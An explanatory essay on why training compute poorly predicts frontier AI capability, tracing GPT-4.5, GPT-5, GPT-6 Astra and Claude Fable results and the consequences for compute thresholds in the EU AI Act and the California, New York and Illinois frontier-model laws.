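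A fit of scores to compute alone would have predicted the size of GPT-4.5's gain fairly well, but not its rank. When GPT-4.5 came out, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 already scored higher. Anthropic told Interconnects that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before GPT-4.5, was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A fit that also allowed for better methods would have predicted a bigger gain, and so would have got both the gain and the rank wrong.

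### How GPT-5 did better with less

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new reasoning techniques let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. For illustration, it supposes that OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With reasoning training, $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training would have matched that performance. Epoch AI stresses that the tenfold saving is a rough figure from limited data and varies by benchmark.

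OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Reasoning training takes many experiments, and each one is slower and more expensive on a larger model, because the model has to write out its attempts. Reasoning training also needs large sets of good practice problems, which take time to build. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model, which was also cheaper to serve. This account is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

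Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch also estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about 5 billion dollars in 2024 to 9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Part of the surprise therefore arises because forecasters count only the final run. But outsiders rarely know how much a company spends on experiments for one model, so total development compute would be hard to use in a forecast.

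GPT-5 probably used about 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. At that compute, the Llama line predicts an ECI of 132, almost 3 points below GPT-4.5. GPT-5 scored 150, so the forecast would have been wrong about both its rank and the size of the gain.

Elapsed time predicted GPT-5's time horizon, as measured by METR, much better than training compute did. Epoch AI found that the time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. By the estimates above, compute grew about 70-fold and then fivefold. If the time horizon had kept growing with compute at the earlier rate, GPT-5's would have been about 4 times GPT-4's, compared with about 23 times if it had kept growing with time.

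### Larger runs that did not lead

Other leading models also fell below the compute trend. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times its compute. At the fivefold yearly growth Epoch AI gives for the largest runs, compute would have risen more than 50-fold over that period. Companies were training much larger models, but those were seldom the best.

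Epoch AI cites Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as a model that passed the threefold mark without clearly beating its rivals on benchmarks, so ranking models by compute would have misplaced it. The size of the error is harder to judge because Behemoth has no ECI value. Llama 4 Maverick, a smaller model in the same family, has an ECI of 133.0, about the same as DeepSeek-V3 from over three months earlier.

xAI's Grok 3 trailed o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the ECI despite its size. The table compares four large models from 2025 with the Llama line. All the compute figures are outside estimates.

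| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Forecast ECI | Actual ECI | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 135 | 138 | 3 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 138 | 139 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 138 | 147 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 1 × 10^26 | 132 | 150 | 18 |

GPT-5 has the lowest forecast of the four models and the highest actual score. The trend line gives accurate forecasts for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which relied mostly on pre-training, even though it was fitted to another company's models and Grok 3 used 12 times as much compute as the largest of them. This is decent evidence that size alone did not make these models hard to predict. The large errors occur for models that had heavy reasoning training.

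### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Post-training compute was growing so fast that tripling it would soon roughly triple total training compute. OpenAI was also about to get many more chips.

OpenAI had been short of chips for very large runs. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a pre-training run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would need about 800,000 Nvidia H100 chips for months, while OpenAI had around 500,000 chips of all kinds at the start of 2025. Even a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used at least 200,000 of those chips.

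OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. At the launch, OpenAI's Aidan Clark called it the company's largest-scale training run, as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. OpenAI pre-trained it on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate data centre in Texas, according to a Chinese news report, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026). OpenAI has not published a FLOP figure. If 100,000 chips as fast as the H100 ran for 90 days at a third of their peak speed, they would perform about 2.4 × 10^26 operations, roughly the estimate for GPT-4.5. Newer chips or a longer run would raise the total. Clark's remark fits Epoch AI's prediction, but the size of the increase is unknown.

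Astra also ranked first on the ECI, with 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Among OpenAI's models, then, higher compute again went with higher rank. Astra's lead over Anthropic depended on the choice of tests, though. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which uses a different index, put Astra level with Sol and 5 points behind Fable 5.1.

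Despite the larger run, Astra scored close to the trend over time. Epoch AI had fitted a straight line to record-setting reasoning models using data from 1 September, two days before the launch. The line gives 165.3 for Astra's release date, less than a point below its actual score, so the release date alone would have predicted the score closely without any compute figure.

### The newest Claude models

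Two months later Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174. Epoch AI's trend line gives about 168 for that week, and the score was about at the top of its 90 per cent interval. Epoch AI's switch to a Bayesian method may account for some of the difference.

Anthropic has not published Fable 5.2's compute. In early December its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less (reported in Chinese by 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, says the figure includes reinforcement learning.

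Epoch AI's table covers seven Claude models released between February and July 2026. The weakest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores 152.2, more than 5 points above Grok 4. Most of the seven are therefore likely better models than Grok 4, with less than a fifth of its estimated compute. Across companies, models' capability rankings had clearly not gone back to following compute.

Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter who estimates the size of frontier models, replied to backslashN that "most" leaves room for the Fable models to have used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If that is right, ranking Anthropic's models by compute also matches ranking them by score, since Fable 5 scores slightly higher than the smaller Opus models. But Nesov had also guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, and now thinks several of them were below 10^26. Errors that large, even for a company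 whose prices and products are public, show how little an outsider's fit can rely on its compute estimates.

### Loss at the frontier

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's pre-training loss from GPT-3.5 onwards in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). These data come closer to a direct test of pre-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that they cover 13 models, measured on text from OpenAI's own codebase. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with later models below 0.8.

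*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the figures for GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and later models as evidence that pre-training has not stalled, which supports the view that GPT-4.5 is on trend. But the pace was slow until recently, as Cotra and Denain's fitted line falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

A forecaster who extended the earlier line into 2026 would have been badly wrong about pre-training, which usually looks like the most regular stage of training. Reasoning training can't explain the change, because these are measurements of base models. The change could come from more compute, better methods or both, and outsiders can't tell which without compute figures. McCandlish's statement suggests that methods matter a great deal, at least at Anthropic. Nesov guesses that new pre-training methods in 2026 were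 worth about as much as tripling the compute.

Loss already includes the effect of better methods, so it should predict a model's rank better than compute does. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that Anthropic can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but that loss does not capture reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心, an unreleased Anthropic model from November had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2 on overall capability. However, a developer can measure loss only after pre-training the model, or at least smaller versions of it.

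Anthropic's next pre-training run, which it has postponed to January 2027, could be a cleaner test of the effect of compute. Nesov guesses that it will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, five times the guess for Fable 5. On the Llama slope, that increase would add less than 6 ECI points, while Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year.

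## What the uncertainty means for compute thresholds

California law counts a model as a "frontier model" only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP. According to McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less, so some of the year's strongest models fall outside the state's rules. How much this matters depends on what legislators want a compute threshold to do.

### The thresholds in force

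Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and regulators presume this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's July 2026 consolidated text of *Article 51* keeps that threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Since 2 August 2026 they have risked fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's 2025 guidelines.

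The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider can contest the EU presumption by arguing that its model is weaker than its compute suggests, and that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable or influential as the most advanced ones.

California's SB 53 (2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers above the threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risk. Officials cannot add a model below the threshold or exempt one above it.

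New York and Illinois have copied this definition. New York will not start enforcing its amended RAISE Act (2026) until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. It adds a requirement for yearly independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

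### What counts as training compute

The EU guidelines go into much more detail than the state laws:

| Use of compute | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic training data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic training data | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
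| Training a larger model that this one is distilled from | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research and evaluations | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |

Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model, 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning and another 2 × 10^24 to generate private training text. The EU would count all three, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above its threshold. The total would be 9 × 10^24 FLOP if it included only the stages that the state laws name.

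The European Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. On Denain's GPQA Diamond trend, 30 per cent more compute corresponds to only 1.4 points, so counting errors matter much less than differences in training methods, which compute counts do not measure.

### Sorting and measuring

Legislators can use a compute threshold to pick out models that officials should examine more closely, which requires only a rough ranking. They can also take crossing the threshold to mean that a model has reached a certain level of capability, which requires an accurate forecast of capability from compute.

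Suppose scores rise 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, and individual models scatter around that trend with a standard deviation of 8 points. A model with a hundred times the compute of another will then score higher about 98 per cent of the time. With ten times the compute it will do so 86 per cent of the time, and with three times, 69 per cent. A compute threshold can therefore sort models by capability quite well if most of them are far above or below it, even though the forecast for each model is poor.

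This assumes that the models were trained with the same methods. Suppose one model used ten times as much compute as another, but the smaller one also had reasoning training worth 15 points. The larger model will then score higher only about 40 per cent of the time, so ranking the two by compute would be less accurate than tossing a coin.

Even when the recipe is fixed, a threshold is hard to measure because it depends on which curve is fitted to the scores. Suppose officials wanted the threshold where a model would score 88 per cent, and used the earlier example of three curves through the same three scores. The straight line would put it at about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the sigmoid starting at 0 at 10^26. On the sigmoid starting at 25, no amount of compute would be enough.

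A threshold meant to measure capability would also have to fall as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold a year since EU legislators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the time now takes about 4 × 10^23. At twofold a year it takes about 1.3 × 10^24, and at tenfold, Ho's best guess, about 10^22. That last figure is below the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

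Judging by their wording, both the EU and California want their thresholds to pick out the leading models. The EU test compares a model with the most advanced ones, and California's legislators wrote that they wanted to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. But the harms they worry about, such as expert help with a biological weapon, depend on what a model can do, not on its rank. Picking out the leading models is enough only while the dangerous models are among them. California's legislators acknowledged in the act's findings that models behind the frontier may one day need their own law.

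### A capable model below the line

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores higher than Llama 3.1-405B on the ECI, even though its training compute was about a twenty-fifth of the EU threshold and Llama's was nearly four times the threshold. Better methods and reasoning training both contributed to this result.

All of these laws count the compute used for reasoning training, but they give every operation the same weight. The gains of o1 and R1-Zero show that an operation spent on reasoning training can improve capabilities more than one spent on pretraining. A developer could take a base model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, add a tenth as much reinforcement learning, and finish at 9.9 × 10^24, still under the EU threshold of 10^25.

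A company could do the same to somebody else's model. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The highest estimate for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning is a fifth of the original training compute.

Distillation also causes the same error. If a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and then distils it into a smaller one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the smaller model is below every threshold but may keep much of the larger one's ability.

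Some of a model's ability also comes from how people run it. The joint essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers gives the example of Claude Code, which connects a Claude model to coding tools and databases. It also shows that o3 does much better with tools than without. Neither change adds to training compute.

### An unremarkable model above the line

Age is the most common reason for this error. Llama 3.1-405B was among the leading models of 2024 and is far behind now, but its training compute will always be above 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues warned in 2025 that the EU threshold would catch many models of earlier generations, and that hundreds of models could exceed it by 2026 under the more aggressive projections. The state threshold of 10^26 FLOP will have the same problem later. A handful of models exceed it now, and analysts expect more than 200 to do so by 2030, according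 to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

A model trained with a weak recipe can also exceed the compute threshold while having only ordinary capabilities, as may have happened with Llama 4 Behemoth. Over-training a small model could in theory have the same result, but a model with 9 billion parameters would need about 185 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, nearly 12 times as many as Llama 3.1-405B processed.

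Benchmark saturation makes this error harder to correct. To show that its model is behind the frontier, a provider needs a test on which the model does clearly worse than the leaders. If the best models score 97 per cent and the provider's model scores 94, the gap is weak evidence that the model is behind.

The two errors have unequal consequences. A weak model above the threshold creates some paperwork for its developer and takes up some of the evaluators' time, whereas a strong model below it may go unexamined. If the threshold is meant to sort models for evaluation, this favours setting it low, but not so low that officials have more models than they can evaluate. It also favours light obligations. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than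 detailed rules can.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

The AI researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Hooker therefore concludes that thresholds as governments had written them were likely to fail. Later evidence supports Hooker on measurement, since the sudden jumps on some benchmarks, the disagreement between curves and the break after o1 all give reason to doubt that a number of operations can indicate how dangerous a model is.

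Heim and Koessler, writing the same year, defend compute as a first filter for choosing which models officials should examine, and leave the judgement about risk to evaluations of the models themselves. Their proposal doesn't require compute to measure danger, so much of Hooker's argument doesn't apply to it. The main disagreement is about whether the riskiest models will reliably be among the largest.

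Heim has since narrowed the claim. The 2025 study that Heim wrote with Erben, Negele and Sevilla recommends using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advises against trying to track a fixed capability level. It proposes raising the EU line to 10^26 FLOP. It also describes two ways in which the approach could fail:

- Developers could keep reusing old base models and improve them with cheap post-training, so that capability rose while compute hardly changed. The researchers thought this would invalidate compute thresholds entirely, but saw no sign of it.
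- Methods could improve faster than compute grew. Regulators would then have to lower the threshold, which would bring in many old models.

Both failures now look closer than they did in 2025. GPT-5 is one sign, and recent progress without much growth in training compute is another. Reinforcement learning now uses a lot of compute, so the first failure hasn't happened in the form that the study described. But an EU threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed the Claude models that McCandlish mentions, which advanced the frontier and are the kind of model the threshold was meant to cover.

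Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers take a position between Hooker's and Heim's. They call compute an increasingly unreliable proxy, but note that developers allocate it before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and officials can compare it across companies. They also predict that frontier capabilities will probably keep appearing at the top of compute spending. That prediction has since held within OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra, but not across companies.

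A compute threshold is therefore still useful for sorting models as long as officials have another way to cover the ones it misses, which the EU has and the American states don't.

### Regular updates

The Commission must change the EU threshold when technology requires it. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. It must consider how early a developer can tell that the law applies, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria all favour keeping compute in some form, and any change to California's definition would need new legislation.

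Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. They also consider a threshold that moves automatically, such as one order of magnitude below the largest known run. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP today. An automatic rule would keep the number of covered models manageable and drop old ones. But it depends on companies disclosing their largest runs, and the researchers warn that companies could time their disclosures to influence the threshold.

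Updating a compute threshold can't fix both errors at once. Raising it excludes unremarkable models but misses more of the capable ones, and lowering it does the opposite. Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers say that updates would be enough if better pre-training were the only change, because every developer's compute needs would then fall together. Updates are probably not enough when developers combine several kinds of compute with different returns.

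### Separate counts

One option is to report reinforcement learning compute separately and give it its own threshold. In the earlier hypothetical example, reinforcement learning raised a model's score by 30 points while total compute only doubled. The model would have crossed a separate threshold of 10^24 FLOP partway through that training.

Nobody knows where to put such a threshold, though, because the returns to reinforcement learning depend on the recipe and the base model, and developers publish little about either. The compute is also harder to count. Erben and colleagues note that chip records can't separate two processes running on the same hardware, so companies would have to rely on formulas and proprietary details to comply with rules about particular techniques. But pre-training and reinforcement learning are separate phases, so chip records can distinguish them if the company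 runs them at different times.

New York's original 2025 bill included a similar fix for distillation. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model cost more than 5 million dollars in compute. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 5 million dollars buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a fourteenth of the main threshold. The amended act has no such clause.

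### Evaluations as a second test

Evaluations would correct both errors most directly, because they measure what a model can do however its developer trained it. The US government has chosen this approach for its voluntary framework, created by a June 2026 executive order that sets no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" by testing their cyber capabilities on classified benchmarks, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

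The drawback of testing is that officials can test a model only once it exists, and they need to know which models to test. Compute can help with both problems. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify regulators three to four weeks before training starts, again when it ends, and once more when the model is final. Regulators would then get advance warning from the compute figure and use evaluations to decide the model's status.

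They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, to detect under-reporting. This check would work poorly today. A comparison with the Llama models would suggest that OpenAI had hidden more than 99 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's training compute, when the real explanation is a better training recipe. The check could still work well for finding capable models below the compute threshold, whatever the reason for their high scores.

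Evaluations also have weaknesses. They can saturate, their results depend on test conditions, and each one covers only some skills. For example, a test of cyber skills gives little warning about a model's biology skills.

### Rules for companies

Epoch AI and the DeepMind paper suggest that governments could regulate organizations instead of individual models. Officials would not have to decide how to count the compute used for distillation or reward models, because the rules would cover everything a company trained. The rules would also reflect spending on experiments, which no current threshold counts.

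The state laws seem to do this with their 500-million-dollar revenue test, but that test only adds obligations for companies that have already trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Even for those companies, the duty to publish a report applies only to models above that threshold. A large developer can therefore release a strong model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP without publishing a report. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices that California still has to make.

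Dropping the compute test for large companies would close that gap, but it would also cover some companies that train nothing dangerous. A revenue test would still miss a small company that adds reasoning training to a free open-weight model, so officials would need evaluations to find such a company.
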